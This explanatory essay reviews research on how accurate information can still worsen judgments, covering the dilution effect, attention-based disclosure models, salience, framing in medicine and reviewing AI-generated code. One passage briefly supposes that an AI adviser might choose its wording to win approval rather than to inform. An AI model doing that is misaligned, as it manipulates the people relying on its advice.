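Seeing the team names made basketball fans more confident in their predictions but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics. One reason was that they tended to bet on familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less. They would have done better to ignore the names, but they had no reason to try because they believed the names improved their predictions.

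Familiarity can still be useful to people who have little other information. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, asked Turkish students to predict English soccer matches. The students knew very little about English soccer, so they chose teams or cities they had heard of, and they did about as well as English students who knew the sport. Famous clubs are often good, but Hall's participants already had each team's win record, which is more direct evidence of how good a team is.

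People can also distract themselves with details they already know. The dissertation *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found that people who thought about details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the most predictive information. Inattention and fatigue did not explain the effect.

### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

One reason is that later facts largely repeat earlier ones. A football team that gains many yards usually scores many points too, so someone who knows the first figure learns less from the second. Suppose a handicapper averages k estimates of a horse's speed, all with errors of the same typical size, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

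k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five estimates are worth about 1.67 independent ones, and 40 estimates are worth only about 1.95. Going from five to 40 reduces the typical error by about 8%, but a handicapper who thought the errors were independent would expect 65%. This mistake is a form of correlation neglect, which means treating signals that share a source as independent. Slovic's handicappers also chose the facts they considered most useful first, so they had less to gain from the later ones.

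Another reason is that people fit new facts into the story they formed first. Oskamp's readers changed fewer answers after each instalment, even though most of their answers were wrong. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) argues that people expect to weigh evidence patiently but start forming an opinion with the first piece, so they may gather or share more information than anyone will use.

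Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases. Some versions included a striking detail that suggested the wrong disease, such as a prostate cancer operation five years earlier in a patient with liver cirrhosis. On a scale from 0 (incorrect diagnosis) to 1 (correct diagnosis), students averaged 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning.

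When the detail came first, the students also spent about a tenth less time per word on the case. This fits with premature closure, settling on a diagnosis too early and giving less thought to the alternatives. But the students may also have read the rest quickly because they were looking for confirmation. The instructions told them to work fast and that first impressions are often correct, which may have made the effect larger.

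People also tend to judge how much they know by how much they have read and how well it fits together. The students who read only one side of a lawsuit, for example, gave narrower ranges than those who read both. The Health Care Blog suggests that having more facts gives people more freedom to pick the ones that suit their story. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional information. A handicapper with 40 facts may feel better informed than one with five, but may combine them less consistently.

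### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant facts can instead make people's judgments less extreme. In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley asked people to predict students' grades. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people made strong predictions when they knew only that a student studied for 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, they moved their predictions towards the average, sometimes dramatically. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

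An irrelevant fact is equally likely in every state, so it doesn't change an ideal Bayesian's posterior. But suppose the investor averages the probabilities that each fact seems to support. A "high" result on the lenient test supports 3/4, and an irrelevant fact about the seller supports 1/2. With one irrelevant fact, the average is 5/8, and the investor still invests. With two, it is 7/12, below the threshold of 3/5, so the investor turns down a project with an expected payoff of 7.5.

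Nisbett and colleagues proposed instead that people predict by resemblance. A student who studies 3 hours a week sounds like someone with poor grades. If the student also plays tennis and keeps plants, the description fits that image less well.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people would do better if they had to justify their predictions. They gave 160 undergraduates descriptions of a student and a psychotherapy patient. At least 80% of people in an earlier test had judged each irrelevant detail useless, and the researchers told participants they could ignore anything they didn't find useful. Irrelevant details still diluted the effect of relevant evidence, and did so more among participants who expected to justify their predictions. Those participants also responded more to additional relevant evidence. Having to justify their predictions made them use more of the information, but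 not get better at telling which parts mattered.

Auditors show the effect too, according to the research reviewed in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017). In 1992 Karl Hackenbrack found that irrelevant evidence made auditors' judgments of fraud risk less extreme. Two later studies found that making auditors accountable did not change the effect, and one of them found that time pressure reduced it. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, found that audit managers and partners were less susceptible than more junior auditors.

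In an experiment with 157 internal auditors, Giordano and Victoravich (2024) found that auditors who read an irrelevant description of a company's chief information officer as gregarious judged the risk they were assessing to be less severe.

Eilifsen and colleagues found that auditors were less prone to dilution when they worked with frequencies, such as the number of fraud cases in a group of clients, instead of probabilities. The improvement was greatest when the irrelevant facts favoured the client. Managers hiding fraud have good reason to supply such facts, which can all be true.

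*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that people expect others to tell them only what is relevant, a reasonable assumption that may explain part of the effect. If an experimenter mentions a student's plants, participants may infer that the plants matter. Eilifsen and colleagues reply that auditors routinely have to separate relevant from irrelevant evidence, so they are less likely to make this assumption.

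Irrelevant details can also make a judgment more extreme. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the result depends on how typical the details are. If the student with few study hours also has a habit that people associate with weak students, people may predict even lower grades because the description better fits their image of a weak student.

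### When more information does help

The best-known experiments are small and unusual. Slovic studied eight people, and Oskamp used a single case, so his result may depend on the details of Joseph Kidd's life history. Luck also limits how accurately anyone can predict races and football games.

Hong, Son and Kim (*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, 2026) used a design based on Oskamp's, in which 86 American undergraduates diagnosed illnesses from symptoms given in three instalments. Overconfidence rose from 15 percentage points to 19 and then 21, but the increase was not statistically significant.

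The students' prior reading made a clearer difference. One group had no medical information, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third kept the sheet throughout. The five-minute group was the most overconfident and about 9 percentage points less accurate than either of the others. In a second experiment, the same students could choose when to stop receiving symptoms. After the first instalment, the five-minute group asked for more in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. The groups were about equally accurate in this experiment, so the evidence that brief study lowers accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it makes people overconfident.

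More information can also improve both accuracy and confidence. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, physicians watched video cases in three parts. As they saw more, they became more confident in correct diagnoses and less confident in incorrect ones. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who collected more information made better estimates and predictions. But participants chose how much to collect, so those who collected more may also have been better at using it.

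New information is most likely to help when it measures something the earlier information didn't. *Plasma biomarkers increase diagnostic confidence in patients with Alzheimer's disease* describes doctors who read clinical reports and then saw blood test results. Among the 120 patients whose diagnosis stayed the same, the doctors' average confidence rose from 78% to 83%. Confidence rose for 91 of these patients, and the diagnosis matched the final one in 74 of those cases. In the other 17, a genuine test result had made the doctors more confident in a diagnosis that turned out to be wrong.

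## Can too much true information hide what matters?

The doctors who saw the blood tests had one new result to take in, but a bank customer or software reviewer may face hundreds of accurate pages, only one of which bears on the decision. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, define attention as the selective use of a scarce mental resource for some tasks and not others. They describe a 1957 experiment in which researchers played listeners a different prose passage in each ear. Listeners could follow only one passage at a time, but had little trouble with a single passage at double speed.

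Readers can miss an important fact among other true facts for three reasons. Their attention is limited, so studying one fact leaves less for another. Striking facts draw attention whether or not they matter to the decision. And too many facts can tire readers or make them stop looking. Economists have precise models of the first two effects, but the evidence about the third is weaker.

### Choosing what to ignore

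A rationally inattentive person treats attention as a cost and pays it only where the expected benefit is greater. Formally, the person decides what to learn by maximising

expected payoff − λ × I

Here I is the mutual information, the average reduction in the person's uncertainty, measured in bits. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) defines λ as the utility cost of each bit. Before the investor's lenient test, the project is equally likely to be good or bad, which is one bit of uncertainty. About 0.81 bits remain after a "high" result and none after a "low" one, so the test removes about 0.46 bits on average. The test is worth 5, so learning the result is better than ignoring it if λ is less than about 10.9.

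Extra information can't leave this reader worse off overall, even counting the cost of attention, because they can freely ignore it. But it can still lead them to a worse decision. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a well-meaning adviser who cares only about the quality of the decision, not the reader's effort. They prove that full disclosure is always best for such an adviser if and only if there is a single issue. With several issues, the adviser may do better by withholding information about one so that the reader pays attention to another.

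Suppose an investor is considering a project. With probability 0.7 it is sound and pays 20, with probability 0.2 it has weak sales and loses 10, and with probability 0.1 it faces a lawsuit and loses 80. The expected payoff is 14 − 2 − 8 = 4, so the investor plans to invest. A short sales note would show whether sales are weak, and a long legal file would show whether there is a lawsuit. The investor has time to read only one.

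| What the investor reads | Expected payoff of the decision | Effort | Payoff minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sales note | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Legal file | 12 | 7 | 5 |

An investor who has both documents reads the sales note. If the adviser withholds the note, the investor reads the legal file, and the expected payoff of the decision rises from 6 to 12. But the effort of reading the file leaves the investor slightly worse off overall, so withholding the note helps only if the decision matters more than the reader's time. That might be true when a doctor reads a patient's records, since the patient suffers from any mistake.

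Withholding information can also backfire. If the legal file took 9 units of effort, the investor wouldn't read it even without the sales note, so withholding the note would lower the expected payoff of the decision from 6 to 4. The adviser therefore has to know what the investor will do without the note.

The adviser has a reason to withhold information because attention takes effort, not because the reader's time is limited. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, point out that if readers had a fixed amount of attention and using it took no effort, an adviser who shared their aims should always disclose everything. The investor would then choose the legal file without help. Withholding also gains nothing when there are only two possible states, because information can then only help tell one state from the other, as Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) explain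 in *Optimal Attention Management*.

Lipnowski and colleagues also work out how much to withhold in an example with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is "true", "false" or "uncertain", and the student loses marks for being far from the right answer. If attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false answers as uncertain. If it takes a fair amount of effort, the teacher should instead exaggerate by emphasising only one side of the uncertain questions. The student knows the teacher's policy, so these messages are vaguer than the full facts but not deceptive. Lipnowski and colleagues compare their problem with earlier work on courts by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), who give examples in which a judge reduces sentencing errors by excluding some evidence that would take jurors a lot of effort to examine.

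### When the sender wants a sale

In Bloedel and Segal's model, working out what the sender's message says takes the receiver effort, and it can take more than the message's information about the project would suggest. Working out whether the lenient test came up "high" or "low" means processing about 0.92 bits of information, but it removes only 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the project. The rest is information about the test's own randomness.

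Bloedel and Segal (2021) argue in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that a sender who shares the receiver's aims should give full details when little is at stake, but send the same message whether the stakes are intermediate or high. The receiver then pays closer attention in the intermediate cases too, because the stakes might be high. Simply telling the receiver what to do in every case wouldn't work, because the receiver would sometimes ignore the recommendation.

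A sender whose aims differ from the receiver's may use detail to distract. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer that maximises its revenue by giving shoppers detailed information that makes them more likely to buy low-quality products by mistake. Shoppers could ignore the page, so they expect to do at least as well as with no information. But they might do better with a simpler page.

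Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a firm that can't lie and has to disclose an unwelcome fact. Suppose a product is worth 20 to a buyer if it is good and −30 if it is bad, and the buyer thinks it is good with probability 0.7. The buyer expects to gain 5, so they plan to buy. One fact would settle whether the product is good, but the buyer doesn't know it exists and so would infer nothing from the firm's silence.

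Now a law forces the firm to mention the fact. The buyer has time to study two items. If the firm lists the fact alone, the buyer studies it, avoids the bad product and expects 0.7 × 20 = 14. The firm therefore adds irrelevant items to the list. With 20 items, a buyer who picks two at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fact and expects 5.9. With 200 items, the buyer expects 5.09.

The buyer could instead check which items are relevant before studying any. If each check takes effort worth 0.5, finding the fact among 20 items takes effort worth about 5 on average, less than the 9 the buyer gains by finding it. Among 200 items it would take about 50, so the buyer gives up. Persson proves that as extra items become cheaper to send, the firm sends more of them and the buyer's expected payoff falls. In the limit, the law has no effect, and the buyer decides as if the firm had said nothing.

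The firm does this only to customers who already plan to buy. Customers who plan to refuse need a reason to change their minds, so the firm clearly explains its best features to them.

Regulators can require firms to disclose information in an easily understood form, but Persson shows that a firm may then complicate the product itself. Suppose a tenant expects a flat to be worth $50 a month more than it costs, but the charges are $150 higher than the tenant assumes. If the landlord lists them as a single total, the tenant rejects the flat. The landlord instead splits them into ten charges, each $15 higher than the tenant assumes. The tenant has time to study only two, discovers $30 of extra cost and still expects to gain $20. The tenant signs and loses $100 a month, although the landlord described every charge accurately and in plain words. This works only if the tenant doesn't suspect that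 the other eight charges are also high.

Competition between sellers can also leave buyers knowing less. In another version of Persson's model, many sellers contact one buyer, who can seriously consider only two offers. If contacting the buyer is expensive, only sellers with good offers do so, and the buyer can safely choose between them at random. As contact gets cheaper, sellers with poor offers join in, and the buyer has to spend effort sorting the offers. When contact costs almost nothing, there are so many poor offers that sorting is no longer worthwhile, so the buyer chooses at random again and has little chance of finding a good offer.

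The buyer therefore receives more messages but reads fewer of them. Persson compares this to pollution, because each seller ignores the trouble their message causes everyone else. If good quality is expensive, sellers also lose their reason to provide it, since buyers can no longer find it.

### Striking facts

In models of rational inattention, people direct their attention to whatever they expect to be most useful. People can do this fairly well when they have a clear reason to. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe a 1970 experiment by Daniel Kahneman in which people did two tasks at once and earned nothing unless they did the main one perfectly. They gave the main task all the attention it needed and the other task only what was left.

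People notice some things involuntarily. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) review evidence that people notice things that contrast with their surroundings, surprise them or are prominently displayed. For example, people get worse at finding a target among green objects when researchers add an irrelevant red one.

Their theory turns this into a rule for making choices. Suppose attribute k of a product has the value aₖ and deserves the weight πₖ. An ideal buyer adds up πₖaₖ across the attributes. A buyer who follows the salience rule first measures how far each attribute differs from its average āₖ among the available products:

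salience of attribute k = |aₖ − āₖ| / |aₖ + āₖ|

The buyer then ranks the attributes by salience. The most salient attribute keeps its full weight, the next attribute's weight is multiplied by δ, the next by δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. Finally, the buyer rescales the weights so that their total stays the same. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer use this approach in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013) to explain how buyers weigh quality against price.

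Suppose two laptops cost the same, and the buyer at first knows only how durable they are. A salesperson then truthfully describes their designs. The table gives each attribute's value in dollars, with δ equal to 1/2.

| | Laptop M | Laptop O |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | 400 | 500 |
| Design | 80 | 20 |
| Full value | 480 | 520 |
| Value with durability at half weight | 280 | 270 |

The buyer chooses O when they know only about durability. An ideal buyer who also knew about the designs would still choose O. But the laptops differ proportionally much more in design than in durability. The salience of design is 0.23 for M and 0.43 for O, compared with about 0.06 and 0.05 for durability. After learning about the designs, the buyer therefore halves the weight on durability and switches to M, which is worth $40 less. Rescaling the weights doesn't change which laptop ranks higher. The buyer made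 this mistake after learning one true and relevant fact, so the amount of information didn't cause it.

Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a smartphone can break, then sells them overpriced insurance. They also describe an experiment by Pachur and colleagues (2018), who varied how long people saw the possible gains and losses of a gamble. People chose more cautiously when they saw the losses for longer, which supports the idea that attention affects what people choose.

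In the Allais choices, people tend to take the safer option in one pair of gambles and the riskier option in the other. Salience theory also makes the unusual prediction that they will take the safer option in both pairs if they can see that the prizes depend on the same random event, because they then notice the rare case where the safer option pays and the riskier one pays nothing. Several experiments have confirmed this.

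The exact weighting rule is less certain. Bushong and colleagues (2021) propose, and report evidence, that people give less weight to an attribute when it varies widely between options. Salience theory predicts nearly the opposite. Salience theory's ranking rule also makes a product's value jump when two attributes swap places in the ranking, although Bordalo and colleagues offer a version without the jumps. The laptop example shows how a striking fact can do harm, but not how often this happens.

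### Does volume make decisions worse?

The best-known experiments on information overload come from the psychologist Jacob Jacoby and colleagues. As Persson reports, people in their 1974 study became worse at picking the best product when the information load was high. In a companion study published in 1973, people spent less time on the information once the load passed a certain point.

These experiments increased the number of brands as well as the amount of information about each brand. Adding brands makes the task harder in itself, because someone who guesses will pick the best of four brands a quarter of the time but the best of 12 only a twelfth of the time. Fewer correct choices therefore don't show that extra facts about the same brands did harm.

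In Persson's main field example, a Swedish pension reform encouraged people to choose up to five funds from a list of 456, and a third of those eligible made no active choice. Persson suggests that information overload was a likely reason. But people may also have been put off by having so many funds to compare, or have thought the default fund was good enough.

A better test would keep the options fixed and add only true facts about them. Slovic's study of horse-race handicappers did this, and average accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that extra facts often fail to help, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Persson cites two reviews, by Edmunds and Morris (2000) and by Eppler and Mengis (2004), as evidence that more information can impair decisions in accounting, marketing and other fields.

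Most evidence on mandated disclosure is about the documents rather than the decisions people make with them. The Pew Health Group examined checking accounts at the ten largest American banks and found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long and that no bank put the key information about fees on a single page. Britain's Office of Fair Trading warned that credit card providers could create "noise" by making information longer and more complex. Persson's model predicts this, but page counts don't show whether customers chose worse accounts. They also don't show that the banks meant to hide anything, since a bank might write a long statement to protect itself from lawsuits.

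### Reviewing code written with AI

Software developers increasingly have to check more work than they can read carefully. Before a change becomes part of a program, another developer usually reviews it. The reviewer can see every line of the change but can still miss a flaw. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which large changes made reviewers less able to find defects and their comments less useful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) likewise describes limited attention as a recurring theme in research on code review.

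AI tools have made code changes take much less effort to write. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding how often various problems came up now compared with then.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
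|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify the change | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows suggest that descriptions can improve without improving understanding. Reviewers encountered missing context less often than before, but more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes. They also reported spending more time trying to understand poorly explained changes.

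One developer described an AI-written change that fixed a problem but would also have damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed this only after approving the change. Another developer said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" changes.

More than half of developers (56%) also agreed that code review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed. And 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

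These are developers' own reports from one company, where about 9% of those invited gave usable answers. Newman and colleagues didn't measure how many defects reviewers missed. A larger change also contains more code that could be wrong, so we can't separate the effect of having more to read from the effect of having a harder job.

Records of actual reviews offer some support. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The reviewers may have been careful or the code may have been worse, but either way the review took more work.

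Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Most did not reject a change simply because AI had written it. They were more willing to review one if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it. Without these, the reviewer has to do work the author skipped.

This resembles Persson's model of sellers who can contact a buyer almost for free. Rahman and colleagues cite research on 294 software projects in which the share of changes accepted from one-time contributors fell 18% below what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Reviewers may be paying less attention to strangers, which would fit the model, or strangers may be sending worse code.

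Using AI to review code doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review, and far more said that it improved the quality and speed of their reviews than said the opposite. But those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who hadn't, perhaps because developers with the most to review were the most likely to turn to AI.

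## Does the wording of the same fact change what experts decide?

Even a reader who finds the one fact that matters, and understands it, may respond to how the sender worded it. Equivalence framing means choosing between logically equivalent statements, such as "90% of patients survive this treatment" and "this treatment kills 10% of patients". A reader who sees only one of these figures can work out the other by subtraction. Emphasis framing changes which facts people hear. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the example of government aid to the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as public spending. Someone who hears only about the spending misses the humanitarian purpose.

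An ideal Bayesian who ignores the speaker's choice of words responds the same way to equivalent statements, because they are true in exactly the same states. Suppose the investor reads in an accurate report that 55% of projects like this one are good. A Bayesian stays out, because 55% is below the threshold of 3/5. If "55% are good" sounds promising enough that the investor goes in, the expected payoff is 20 × 0.55 − 30 × 0.45 = −2.5. An investor who read that 45% are bad might have stayed out and kept 0, and one who read nothing would have done so.

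### Reference points and labels

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Participants were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and were asked to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. About three quarters chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. About three quarters of this group chose the gamble.

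Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory explains the reversal by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "200 saved" suggests a reference point where everyone dies, and "400 die" suggests one where everyone lives. In a later version of the theory, which Kühberger sets out, the typical person values outcomes like this:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

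The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional life count slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 93. When the same options are described as deaths, the certain option is worth −439 and the gamble −418, so the gamble looks better. Loss aversion multiplies both values by the same 2.25, so the reversal comes entirely from the exponent.

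Prospect theory doesn't explain why wording matters when there is no gamble, as when a shop labels minced beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Kühberger reports that most researchers attribute this effect to association, with "lean" bringing good things to mind and "fat" bad ones. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, tested whether medical training protects people from framing. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer* sets out a version of the problem with these figures:

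| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some participants read the chances of living and others read the chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read the chances of living. According to *Puzzle*, a Statistics.com page, 84% of the doctors who read survival rates chose surgery, compared with 50% of those who read mortality rates.

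Prospect theory's curve can produce both this result and the one in the disease problem, although positive wording made people more cautious there and more willing to risk dying in the operation here. With the exponent of 0.88, the difference between 90 and 100 survivors counts for 5.1, while the difference between 10 deaths and none counts for 7.6. Surgery's advantage after five years counts for 7.1 in survivors and 6.3 in deaths. If only these two comparisons matter and they matter equally, the theory favors surgery when the outcomes are given as survival and radiation when they are given as mortality.

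McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to particular dates. These changes alter the information, so they are not equivalence framing.

### A third fewer deaths

Doctors often learn about a drug's benefit from a single number. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that lowers the risk of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%. A company could truthfully say that the drug halves the risk (the relative reduction), lowers it by 5 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or prevents one hip fracture for every 20 patients who take it for three years.

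These statements are equivalent only for a reader who knows that the original risk was 10%. A drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 also halves it. A relative reduction on its own therefore words the benefit favourably and leaves out the original risk, and a doctor who doesn't ask about that risk is also neglecting missing evidence.

Cochrane reviewed 35 studies of statistical formats. On average, people found a treatment 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive when they read the relative risk reduction than when they read the absolute one. They also thought the benefit was larger, although they understood both formats about equally well. Health professionals and consumers did not differ overall.

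*What do we know about communicating risk?* likewise reports that relative figures influence professionals' decisions much more than absolute ones. It also reports that few patients with high blood pressure said they would refuse treatment when they read the relative reduction in risk, compared with 23% when they read the absolute reduction and 32% when they read how many patients had to take the drug for one to benefit.

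In Geneva, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently discharged patients answered a postal survey about an imaginary drug trial. The new drug saved more lives than the old one but had more side effects. Each person read the result in one of four formats, assigned at random.

| Wording of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug better | Patients who rated it better |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survive, against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
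| 4% die, against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fall by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three statements | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The first two rows are a pure case of equivalence framing, and the wording changed the doctors' ratings by 16 percentage points. The relative figure changed them more, but it also left out the original death rate. The doctors were rating a drug on paper, and none of the comparisons in Cochrane's review measured actual behavior. These results show that wording affects doctors' judgments, but they don't show how much it affects what doctors prescribe.

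### How large is the effect, and where does it fail?

The framing effect has held up well in large replications. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis that put the average effect at 0.52 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A project that repeated the disease problem in many laboratories and counted every result found an effect of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size. In an earlier meta-analysis of similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss.

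Effects of this size also appear in moral judgments. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people read each wording, though it found signs of publication bias.

Other kinds of framing have much weaker effects. A message is about equally persuasive whether it tells people what they will gain by doing something or what they will lose by not doing it. Framing may also change attitudes more than intentions. In a meta-analysis on food that Kühberger cites, positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05.

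Experts don't always show a framing effect. The dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine* found a typical framing effect when physicians chose treatments for patients with haemophilia, but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. The physicians' views of the patients seem to have mattered too, so the missing effect isn't evidence of better reasoning.

A more encouraging result comes from intensive care. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* asked people to predict whether patients would leave hospital alive. It measured their chance of ranking a patient who survived above one who died, so guessing would score 0.5. Senior physicians scored 0.85 when asked about the chance of survival and 0.79 when asked about the chance of death. The people making decisions on the patients' behalf scored 0.69 and 0.56, and the lower score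 was no better than guessing. But the score depends only on how people rank the patients, so it wouldn't change if a question about death made a doctor more pessimistic about every patient by the same amount.

Training may help a little. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that medical students and residents in Argentina became modestly less susceptible to framing after they studied probability and statistics. The effect of wording a single quality positively or negatively, as with the beef, was among the hardest to remove. Kühberger finds no consistent link between framing effects and thinking style, and only a small effect of skill with numbers.

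### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) object that two logically equivalent statements can still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. Sher and McKenzie call two wordings "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Otherwise the choice conveys information that an ideal Bayesian should use.

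McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, review the evidence on how people choose and interpret wording. In one experiment, people describing a research team's record were more likely to mention its successes if they had read that the team was strong. Listeners pick up on such habits. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When asked for the "half-empty" cup, they were more likely to hand over the one that had been full.

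A study of basketball ratings connects these inferences to framing effects. People rated a player more highly if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60% of shots". Those who read "made" also tended to guess that typical players scored less often. The researchers then gave these guesses to other people, along with both of the player's percentages, and the guesses alone produced a similar difference in ratings. People who knew basketball well showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how often players usually score. In a medical problem, where that knowledge didn't help, framing affected them as much as everyone else.

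Whether a listener should react to the wording depends on how the speaker chose it. Suppose a patient thinks a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the standard one. A frank doctor says "85% survive", rather than "15% die", in 80% of cases where the treatment is better and 40% of cases where it is worse. Hearing "85% survive" should raise the patient's probability that the treatment is better to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3. But a salesperson would say "85% survive" in every case, so the same words should leave the probability at 1/2. A patient who draws the same conclusion from the salesperson's wording as from the doctor's will overrate the treatment, even though the statement is true.

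People seem to adjust when they know the speaker is working against them. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) paired 146 students. One student, the speaker, chose how to word a description, and the other, the listener, guessed the reference point behind it. When both scored for a correct guess, speakers chose informative wordings and listeners drew the right inferences. When speakers scored only for wrong guesses, their wording no longer depended on the reference point, and listeners stopped drawing inferences from it.

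Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested whether this adjustment also reduces the framing effect. In six experiments with 1,211 people in total, the effect was consistently smaller when the speaker and listener were competitors, but only sometimes smaller when the speaker had limited freedom to choose the wording. If the effect came entirely from leaked information, it should disappear when listeners know that the speaker had no choice. The fact that it persisted suggests that associations or reference points also contribute, unless participants failed to think about the limit.

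Both studies made the conflict of interest obvious. A doctor reading a drug advertisement may be on guard, but a manager reading advice from a colleague or an AI system may not know whether the adviser chose the wording to inform or to win approval. The leakage argument justifies reacting to the wording only to the extent that the manager has good reason to think the adviser is being frank.

The argument is also weaker for choices such as surgery or radiation, where both treatments are described with the same wording. Even if "90% survive" suggests that a survival rate is high, it isn't clear why describing both treatments this way should favour surgery. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the leakage explanation for choices between certain and risky options.

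People often have no settled preference, which is one defence of choices that change with the wording. A patient may not know how to weigh a 10% chance of dying in surgery against a better chance of being alive in five years. If neither treatment is better by the patient's own values, it isn't a mistake for the choice to depend on the wording. This is a good reason not to treat every framing effect as harmful, but the speaker can still decide which treatment the patient gets by choosing the wording.

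Inconsistent choices can also leave people worse off whatever happens, as McKenzie and colleagues accept. Suppose someone prefers a certain gain of $48 to an even chance of winning $100, and then prefers an even chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50. These choices leave them either $48 up or $52 down. The opposite choices would have left them either $50 up or $50 down, which is $2 better in each case. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky found that people made pairs of choices like this. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such carefully matched choices are common outside the laboratory.

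They also challenge the idea that people regret being influenced by wording. In one experiment, participants considered a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice. That view is reasonable if the doctor wants to help, but it would also make people who hold it easy to influence if the doctor had another motive.

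### Showing both wordings

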